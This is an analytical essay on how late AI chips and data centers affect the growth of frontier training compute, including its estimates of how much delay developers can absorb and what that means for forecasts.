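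The quarterly figures could hide a short pause in sales growth. Nvidia's fiscal quarter ran from November to January, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* splits each fiscal quarter's sales evenly across its months. Blackwell production was still ramping up, so more of the Blackwell chips probably shipped in January than an even split assumes. If all of them shipped that month, sales in the last calendar quarter of 2024 were 1.4 million H100-equivalents, hardly more than in the quarter before.

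Chips that Nvidia has sold may also not be ready for training. Nvidia sold most Blackwells in racks, and the early racks were too unreliable for large runs. Excluding Blackwell, quarterly sales were nearly flat from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, at 1.36, 1.39, 1.40 and 1.40 million H100-equivalents. If they had grown 2.5 times a year, they would have reached 2.7 million by the second quarter of 2025. The supply of new chips ready for large training runs may therefore have been about half of what buyers could have expected.

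Developers could still use the early Blackwells to serve customers, which would have freed Hopper chips for training. Hopper sales also rose again in Nvidia's quarter ending in July 2025, according to Epoch AI, even though Nvidia had called the transition to Blackwell "nearly complete". If training compute didn't dip in mid-2025, developers probably both moved work between chips and bought older ones.

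Epoch AI finds that new capacity from chip sales has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. It also finds some signs that growth slowed further in 2026, but this slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips. Nvidia hadn't recorded any Rubin sales as of the quarter ending in July. Such a lull can happen even when the next generation is on time, because sales of the old chips level off before the new ones arrive.

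Other suppliers can offset some of the lull. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If world sales were 2.5 times those of a year earlier, the extra million was about a tenth of the third-quarter total.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. It came out in August 2025, when the Blackwell delay would have been most likely to cause a dip in training compute, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease mainly to a change in where extra compute was most useful.

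Until about September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer that spent $2 million on post-training could match GPT-4.5 with $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million.

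OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, data and time. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and OpenAI wanted a better model quickly, so it scaled up post-training on a smaller model.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives more weight to hardware. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT generations, its training run would have used 10²⁷ FLOP and occupied about half of those GPUs for three months, which Josh You called "pretty irresponsible". On this view, better post-training and a chip shortage both kept GPT-5 small.

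OpenAI would probably have been short of hardware for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run even if Blackwell had arrived on time. At 40% utilization, finishing a run that size in three months takes about 320,000 H100s, or 83% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024. With the GB200s that Microsoft had planned, the share would still have been 60%.

GPT-4.5 is better evidence of substitution, though not for late Blackwell chips, since OpenAI probably trained it before they were due. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute for the model. "We had to go to multicluster training", he said in a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*. He doesn't say in the quoted passage how far apart the clusters were.

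In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs because post-training compute was growing too fast to stay cheap for much more than a year. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra was its largest run so far supports that prediction.

### Why a dip would be hard to see

Even if growth in training compute dipped, the available estimates might not show it. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only nine have high-precision estimates, and eight have no estimate, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When developers don't publish enough details, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores, but it doesn't do this for reasoning models because extra computing during use also raises their scores. The method stopped being useful for many leading models at about the time Blackwell was late.

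When Epoch AI tested benchmark-based estimates of training compute on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. If such errors are independent, it would take roughly 100 models to distinguish an average shortfall of a factor of 1.2 from chance. For a factor of 2.3, about six models would be enough, but only if all their developers had relied entirely on the late chips.

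Release dates add more noise. Epoch AI dates each model by its public release because it often doesn't know when training began. Each month a company holds a model back puts the model's training compute a further factor of 1.14 below the trend, so a six-week wait for safety testing would look the same in the data as the average effect of the Blackwell delay.

The trend also follows the largest models from any developer. If OpenAI's chips are late but xAI's are not, the largest run can stay on trend while OpenAI falls behind. On-time suppliers and sites offset late ones in the same way, and Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each had the largest single site at some point since August 2024. The trend is therefore a better guide to the industry than to any one company, and it doesn't show whether each company found substitutes for its late hardware.

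### Why is the trend so smooth?

Training compute has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate for years, even though late chips and many other things could disrupt it. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, offered an explanation in an interview, Filan's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, but he called it a guess and said the question keeps him awake at night.

He attributes the growth mostly to higher spending. AI chip performance per dollar had improved by only about 35% a year, so developers had to spend much more each year to sustain the growth. They raise their budgets step by step because they learn from each run how to train a larger one, and a huge run with an untested method could fail. They also benefit from waiting because algorithms keep improving.

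Spending figures support the first part. Epoch AI finds that training costs grow 3.5 times a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49 times. Multiplied together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2 times a year, close to the fivefold growth in compute. The match is partly circular, since analysts often calculate a model's cost from its compute, but company spending gives a similar result. Epoch AI found that compute spending grows threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which would buy 4.5 to 6 times as much compute each year. However, much of that spending goes to serving customers rather than training.

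If money drives the growth in training compute, a late chip generation should matter little, because developers can spend the same budget on older chips. A late data center is harder to replace, so the data center delays of 2026 are a better test of whether developers can find substitutes than the Blackwell delay was.

Individual developers increase training compute in jumps and pauses, which fits less well with the idea that they scale up in cautious steps. xAI used 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Grok 2 in August 2024 and 4.6 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 3 six months later, a 15-fold increase while the overall trend grew 2.3-fold. Grok 4 used only about 10% more than Grok 3. OpenAI increased its compute about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, then reduced it for GPT-5. Much of the overall trend's smoothness comes from combining developers whose jumps happen at different times.

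Logarithmic charts also make growth look smoother. On one covering 10,000-fold growth, a 1.2-fold shortfall is about 2% of the height. The long-run trend can be predictable even if every delay causes a small dip. In the interview, Filan recalled a story written around 2021 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which the best model of 2024 had taken 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That equals Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, though Sevilla said the estimate could be off by a factor of five.

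### What would decide the question

During the Blackwell delay, xAI reached the trend with older chips and OpenAI's capacity kept growing quickly. Training compute can therefore keep growing when a chip generation is late, but this evidence doesn't rule out a temporary shortfall by a factor of 1.2 or even 2 in mid-2025. There is even less evidence for 2026. Chip sales and the largest sites have kept growing, but companies haven't published compute figures for their main training runs, so outsiders can't tell whether those runs kept up.

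The best test would compare developers that were waiting for the late hardware with those that weren't. In early 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta were waiting for GB200s, while Google had its own TPUs. If OpenAI and Meta had not substituted anything for the late chips, their training runs should have become smaller relative to Google's, then caught up once the chips arrived. A change that affected all developers, such as the move toward post-training, would mostly cancel out in this comparison.

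To tell whether training compute kept growing while hardware was late, researchers would need the start date, chip type and total chip-hours of each main training run, along with the developer's original delivery schedule. Monthly counts of working chips by generation would also show whether a developer bought older chips, moved them from other work or waited. Satellite images and permits already show roughly when large sites open, but not which training runs use them.

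## How much delay can these options absorb together?

Combining the gains from the separate options gives an estimate of how much delay developers could absorb. Public data are too rough to show how much they have actually absorbed.

| Option | Gain | Slack for a late site | Slack for a late chip generation | Reusable? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer run | 1.15 to 2.15 (late site), 1.46 to 2.73 (late chips) | 1.3 to 7.2 months | 9.6 to 25.6 months | Once | Better algorithms make a later start worthwhile |
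| Older chips | 1.43 to 2.27 | Little | 9.1 to 20.9 months | With each generation | Power at the site, then supply |
| Linked sites | 1.7 to 3.0 | 5.0 to 10.2 months | Little | Mostly once | The run already uses every large site |
| Renting, one developer | 1.3 to 2.0 | 2.5 to 6.5 months | 6.7 to 17.7 months | While others have chips to spare | Owners need the chips back |
| Renting, all five leaders | 1.0 to 1.25 | 0 to 2.1 months | 0 to 5.7 months | Once | Other users hold long contracts |
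| Moving a tenth of the fleet | 1.2 to 2.4 | 1.7 to 8.3 months | 4.7 to 22.7 months | Yes, if the chips go back | Too few chips for experiments and customers |
| Higher utilization | 1.08 to 1.35 | 0.7 to 2.8 months | 2.0 to 7.7 months | Once | Chips always wait for some data |

A single developer with a late site could absorb far less delay than the 35 months that the highest figures add up to, because several rows cover the same chips.

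### When gains multiply

The compute of the main run can be written as

main run's compute = fleet × share × utilization × running time,

where the fleet is all of the developer's chips in H100-equivalents and the share is the part that works on the main run. Gains multiply only when they raise different factors.

Renting chips and buying older ones both enlarge a developer's fleet, but the two options can overlap. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it got about 300,000 H100-equivalents, many of them in Hopper chips, so the deal counts as both renting and using older chips. If a training run combined those chips with chips elsewhere, the deal would count as multi-site training too. However many options it counts toward, it would enlarge a fleet of 1 million H100-equivalents by a factor of only 1.3.

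Linking sites adds no chips to the fleet, but it lets a developer use a larger share of the fleet for its main training run than one site can hold. Suppose a developer has 1 million H100-equivalents split equally among four sites, and its main run fills one of them. Linking a second site doubles the run's compute by moving 250,000 H100-equivalents from other work to the main run. Linking sites and reallocating chips therefore produce the same doubling, which should be counted only once in the combined total.

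Rented chips can also serve customers' requests, which frees other chips for training. A developer might have 1 million H100-equivalents, with 100,000 on the main run. If it rents 300,000 more to serve customers and moves 300,000 of its own to the run, the run grows fourfold, to 400,000. This gain already includes the fleet's 1.3-fold growth, since the run's share of the fleet grew about 3.1-fold and 1.3 × 3.1 is about 4. Multiplying the 4 by another 1.3 would count the rented chips twice. The safest method is to count the H100-equivalents on the main run before and after, then multiply the ratio by any change in running time.

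The compute trend also includes some of these gains. Each year, training runs get longer, utilization improves, and the leading developers take a larger share of the world's chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the leading company's compute would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year through 2027, with the world's stock growing by a factor of 2.25 and the company's share by a factor of 1.5. On that projection, a developer that raises its share by half during a year-long delay has only matched the trend's growth in share, so the increase doesn't offset the delay.

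### Low, middle and high gains

The cases below use three sets of assumptions. In each, the developer moves a tenth of its fleet to the main run and extends the run to the 8.6-month limit. The cases leave out higher utilization because the trend already includes much of it.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run's planned share of the fleet | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Gain from moving a tenth of the fleet | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
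| Planned length of run | 7.5 months | 7.5 months | 4 months |
| Gain from a longer run | 1.15 | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Combined gain without renting | 1.53 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Gain from renting (one developer only) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.57 |
| Combined gain with renting | 1.53 | 3.0 | 6.8 |

The middle set fits the spending data best. It assumes a run that uses 10% of the fleet for 7.5 months, which takes about 6% of a year's compute, compared with 19% in the low set and 3% in the high set. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 accounted for 9.6% of its R&D compute spending, or about 7% of all its compute spending. These figures cover one company in one year and measure dollars rather than operations, but they suggest that both the low and high sets are fairly extreme.

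Dividing the shortfall by the combined gain gives the remaining shortfall. If a factor of 2 remains, the main run gets half of its planned compute.

| Case | Shortfall | Uncovered, low | Uncovered, middle | Uncovered, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip generation 6 months late, older chips on sale | 1.26 | none | none | none |
| Chip generation 6 months late, no older chips | 1.9 | 1.24 | none | none |
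| One site 12 months late, small part of the developer's growth | 1.14 | none | none | none |
| One site 12 months late, most of the developer's growth | 2.9 | 1.9 | none | none |
| All new capacity 12 months late | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | none |

The chip and industry-wide cases leave out renting, because most developers would be short at the same time.

### A chip generation six months late

If developers can fill their new buildings with previous-generation chips, one in place of each new chip, the average shortfall is only a factor of 1.26. Even the low gains cover this without any extra older chips, and they would cover a delay of nearly 11 months.

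The result is worse if the older chips are no longer on sale, because the new buildings then stand empty. This has the same effect as finishing the sites six months late, and the shortfall rises to 1.9. With the low gains, the main run gets about 80% of its planned compute.

Production of the old generation winds down about a year after the new one ships in volume, so this is mainly a risk late in the changeover. It probably isn't the situation with Rubin. In July, KeyBanc analyst John Vinh expected Nvidia to make up for a slight Rubin delay by shipping more B300s, which are Blackwell chips, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin Hardware Rollout May Be Slightly Delayed* (2026). He blamed the delay on Rubin's heat lid and on slow approval of SK Hynix's HBM4 memory. Both parts are made for the new chip, so problems with them need not hold up production of the old one. Nomura's November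 forecast of fewer Rubin chips but almost as many racks fits Vinh's expectation.

A single run can have a much larger shortfall than the average of 1.26. Dean put a Rubin chip's speed at 2.4 times a B200's. Suppose a developer planned a fleet of 1 million H100-equivalents and reserved 300,000 of them, all Rubin chips, for one run. The same number of B200s would provide only 125,000 H100-equivalents. Moving 100,000 from other work would raise the total to 225,000, and extending the run from 7.5 to 8.6 months would bring its compute to 86% of the plan. If the run had needed only 100,000 H100-equivalents, the B200s would provide 42,000, and the 100,000 from other work would more than make up the difference.

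### One site twelve months late

A late site does more damage when it accounts for more of the developer's planned growth. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and SpaceXAI had 615,000. During 2026 OpenAI's Abilene site grew by about 770,000 and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 by about 1.2 million. If each expansion had come a year late, OpenAI would have missed 2026 growth equal to about 44% of its end-2025 compute, and SpaceXAI would have missed growth equal to about 195% of its own.

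If OpenAI's fleet had grown 3.6-fold in 2026, it would have reached 6.3 million H100-equivalents. Without the growth at Abilene, it would have reached 5.5 million, which is lower by a factor of only 1.14. SpaceXAI would have stayed at 615,000 instead of reaching 1.8 million, which is lower by a factor of 2.9.

OpenAI could also have trained at Fairwater Atlanta. A tenth of 5.5 million is 550,000, which fits within that site's 769,000. To double a run of that size, OpenAI would have had to link Atlanta to another site.

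SpaceXAI would have needed nearly everything in the middle set. A longer run, a doubled share of the fleet and a rented site almost a third the size of its remaining fleet together give a gain of 3.0, just above the shortfall. With the low gains, its main run would have had about half the planned compute. A developer that builds one campus therefore takes a much larger risk than one that spreads the same total capacity across several.

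### All new capacity twelve months late

If no new capacity opens anywhere for a year, the shortfall is the full 3.6. The low gains absorb 4.0 months of the delay, the middle gains absorb 7.8 months, and the high gains absorb all twelve.

The loss would be smaller if the leading developers kept raising their share of the world's chips while the total stood still. If their share grew by a factor of 1.5, as Dean projected, the shortfall would fall to a factor of 2.4, and the middle gains would almost cover it. His forecast has held up well so far. He expected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that companies had bought about 20 million and were running about 16 million. But with no new capacity opening, the leaders would have to take existing chips from other customers.

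If instead buildings are late but chips arrive on time, developers can put the new chips into existing buildings. If Rubin delivers 2.7 times as much compute per megawatt as Blackwell (half of what Nvidia claims), replacing a quarter of a Blackwell fleet at the same power would multiply its compute by about 1.4. That would cover another 3.3 months of delay, though the developer would be removing chips with years of use left in them.

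A year is much longer than the delays reported so far. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes satellite data from the firm SynMax, which indicated that major projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others would be more than three months late, though the companies denied it. If every leading site slipped by three months, compute would fall short by a factor of 1.4, and even the low gains would cover that.

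### Which assumption matters most

Starting from the middle set in the industry-wide case, which covers 7.8 months, the table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Delay covered |
|---|---|---|
| Planned length of the main run | 8.6 to 4 months | 6.5 to 13.7 months |
| Part of the fleet moved to the run | 5% to 20% | 5.1 to 11.6 months |
| Longest worthwhile run | 6.1 to 14.2 months | 6.5 to 12.5 months |
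| Main run's share at the start | 30% to 7% | 4.0 to 9.6 months |
| Yearly growth of training compute | 6 to 4 times | 6.8 to 9.5 months |

The planned length of the training run matters most, but developers rarely publish it for their largest models. The next two assumptions matter almost as much. Business decisions rather than technical limits determine how many chips a developer will move, so outsiders can only guess the number.

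The growth rate of training compute matters least, even though Epoch AI's 90% interval for it is wide, at 4 to 6 times a year. Knowing the length of one recent frontier training run would help a forecaster more than a better estimate of the growth rate.

The availability of older chips matters more than anything in the table when a chip generation is late, as does a site's share of the developer's growth when only that site is late.

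### After the delay

How much more delay a developer can absorb depends on whether its later sites open on time. Suppose a developer with middle-set plans gets its new sites six months late, a shortfall of 1.9. It extends its run to 8.6 months and raises the run's share of the fleet from 10% to 17%. The share can return to 10% if later sites open on their original dates, but if they also open six months late, it has to stay at 17% just to keep the run on the trend.

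A second slip of six months then has to come entirely out of the fleet, because the run can't usefully get longer.

| Total delay | Share of the fleet needed to stay on trend |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 6 months | 17% |
| 12 months | 31% |
| 18 months | 60% |
| 24 months | 113% |

OpenAI used about half of its compute for R&D in 2025. If a developer with a similar split tried to stay on trend, its training run would need more chips than it has for all its R&D after the third slip, and more than it owns or rents after the fourth. In practice, the developer would fall below the trend sooner, probably around the second slip, when the run would take nearly two-thirds of its R&D compute and leave little for experiments.

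To make up a six-month delay within a year, hardware would have to grow 6.8-fold that year instead of 3.6-fold. A single developer can manage this when a late site and the next planned site open close together. The industry as a whole probably can't if a shortage of power or electrical equipment caused the delay, because the same shortage would delay the next sites too.

Slow fleet growth also uses up the room to give the main run a larger share of the fleet. If a developer's fleet grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year, as the world's quarterly chip sales do, the main run's share has to grow by a factor of 1.44 a year to keep the run on trend. At that rate, the share rises from 10% to 20% in 1.9 years, even without any delay.

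Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reached a similar figure in 2025, estimating that even if investment slowed, developers could keep training compute growing fivefold for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their compute. A developer that does this can't use the same chips to cover for a late site. So the reserve is probably smaller in 2027 than it was in 2025, unless fleets have grown as fast as the largest runs.

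### Moving the curve back or ignoring the delay

Forecasters who hear of a twelve-month delay often either move the whole projection of training compute back by twelve months or leave it unchanged. To compare these two approaches, the next table converts each result into months behind the compute trend, counted by release date.

By that measure, extending a run from 7.5 to 8.6 months gains almost nothing, so the low and middle columns exclude it. In the high column, a four-month run has to be extended to 7.2 months in the industry-wide case, which delays the model by 3.2 months.

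| Case | Delay | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip generation late, older chips on sale | 6 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chip generation late, no older chips | 6 months | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| One site late, small part of growth | 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One site late, most of growth | 12 months | 5.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| All new capacity late | 12 months | 7.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Moving the curve back by the full delay is more accurate than ignoring the delay when the run ends up behind by more than half of the delay. This happens only when the delay is industry-wide and gains are low. When one large site is late and gains are low, the two approaches are about equally wrong. In all other cases, ignoring the delay is more accurate.

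When forecasting the industry record, it is nearly always right to ignore one developer's late site, because a rival can set the record instead. But the delay does matter when forecasting which company will lead, since SpaceXAI could have fallen half a year behind in the example.

Moving the training compute curve back by the full length of a hardware delay overstates the loss, even if developers do nothing in response. Hardware supplies only part of the growth in training compute, so losing a year of hardware growth sets the run back by 9.6 months as long as runs keep getting longer. However, the options can offset only a fixed amount of delay. For an industry-wide delay, moving the curve back becomes the better choice after about 7 months with the low gains and 17 months with the middle gains. It is also right for forecasts of total computing capacity, because giving the main run a larger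 share doesn't increase the total.

Many reported delays are too small or too vague to justify changing a forecast. Epoch AI expects its opening dates for the largest sites to be within three months of the true date 80% of the time, so a forecaster who hears of a two-month slip has learned little. SemiAnalysis disputes the widely repeated claim that half of the US data centers planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation, arguing that almost all of the affected projects were speculative, had not started construction, and were never going to open in 2026. A careful forecaster would already have left these projects out, so pushing the forecast back because of them would subtract the same capacity twice.

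Data center delays also don't translate directly into delays in AI progress. In *AI in 2026*, the investor David Cahn predicted that 2026 would be the "Year of Delays" for both data centers and AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He was right about the data centers, but Epoch AI found in November that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen steadily, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models in September 2024.

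Both habits depend on a constant growth rate, but growth slows if each new scale of hardware takes longer to build than the last. Epoch AI estimated that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data center one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. Its best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. At 3.6 times a year, a tenfold increase in hardware takes 1.8 years. Adding a year to that would slow growth to 2.3 times a year. Adding four months, which Epoch AI also considered plausible, would slow it to 2.9 times a year.

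Forecasts that ignore a slowdown like this become less accurate each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combined a model of AI progress with OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which imply slower growth. In that scenario, which the paper calls mainly illustrative, AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives four years later than it would without the slowdown, and more demanding milestones are delayed longer.

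The slowdown hasn't shown up in spending so far. When Epoch AI wrote about lead times, OpenAI's compute spending had grown about 2.2-fold in a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has since committed to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending. This is only weak evidence against longer lead times, because companies pay for much of their hardware well before it can run a training job.
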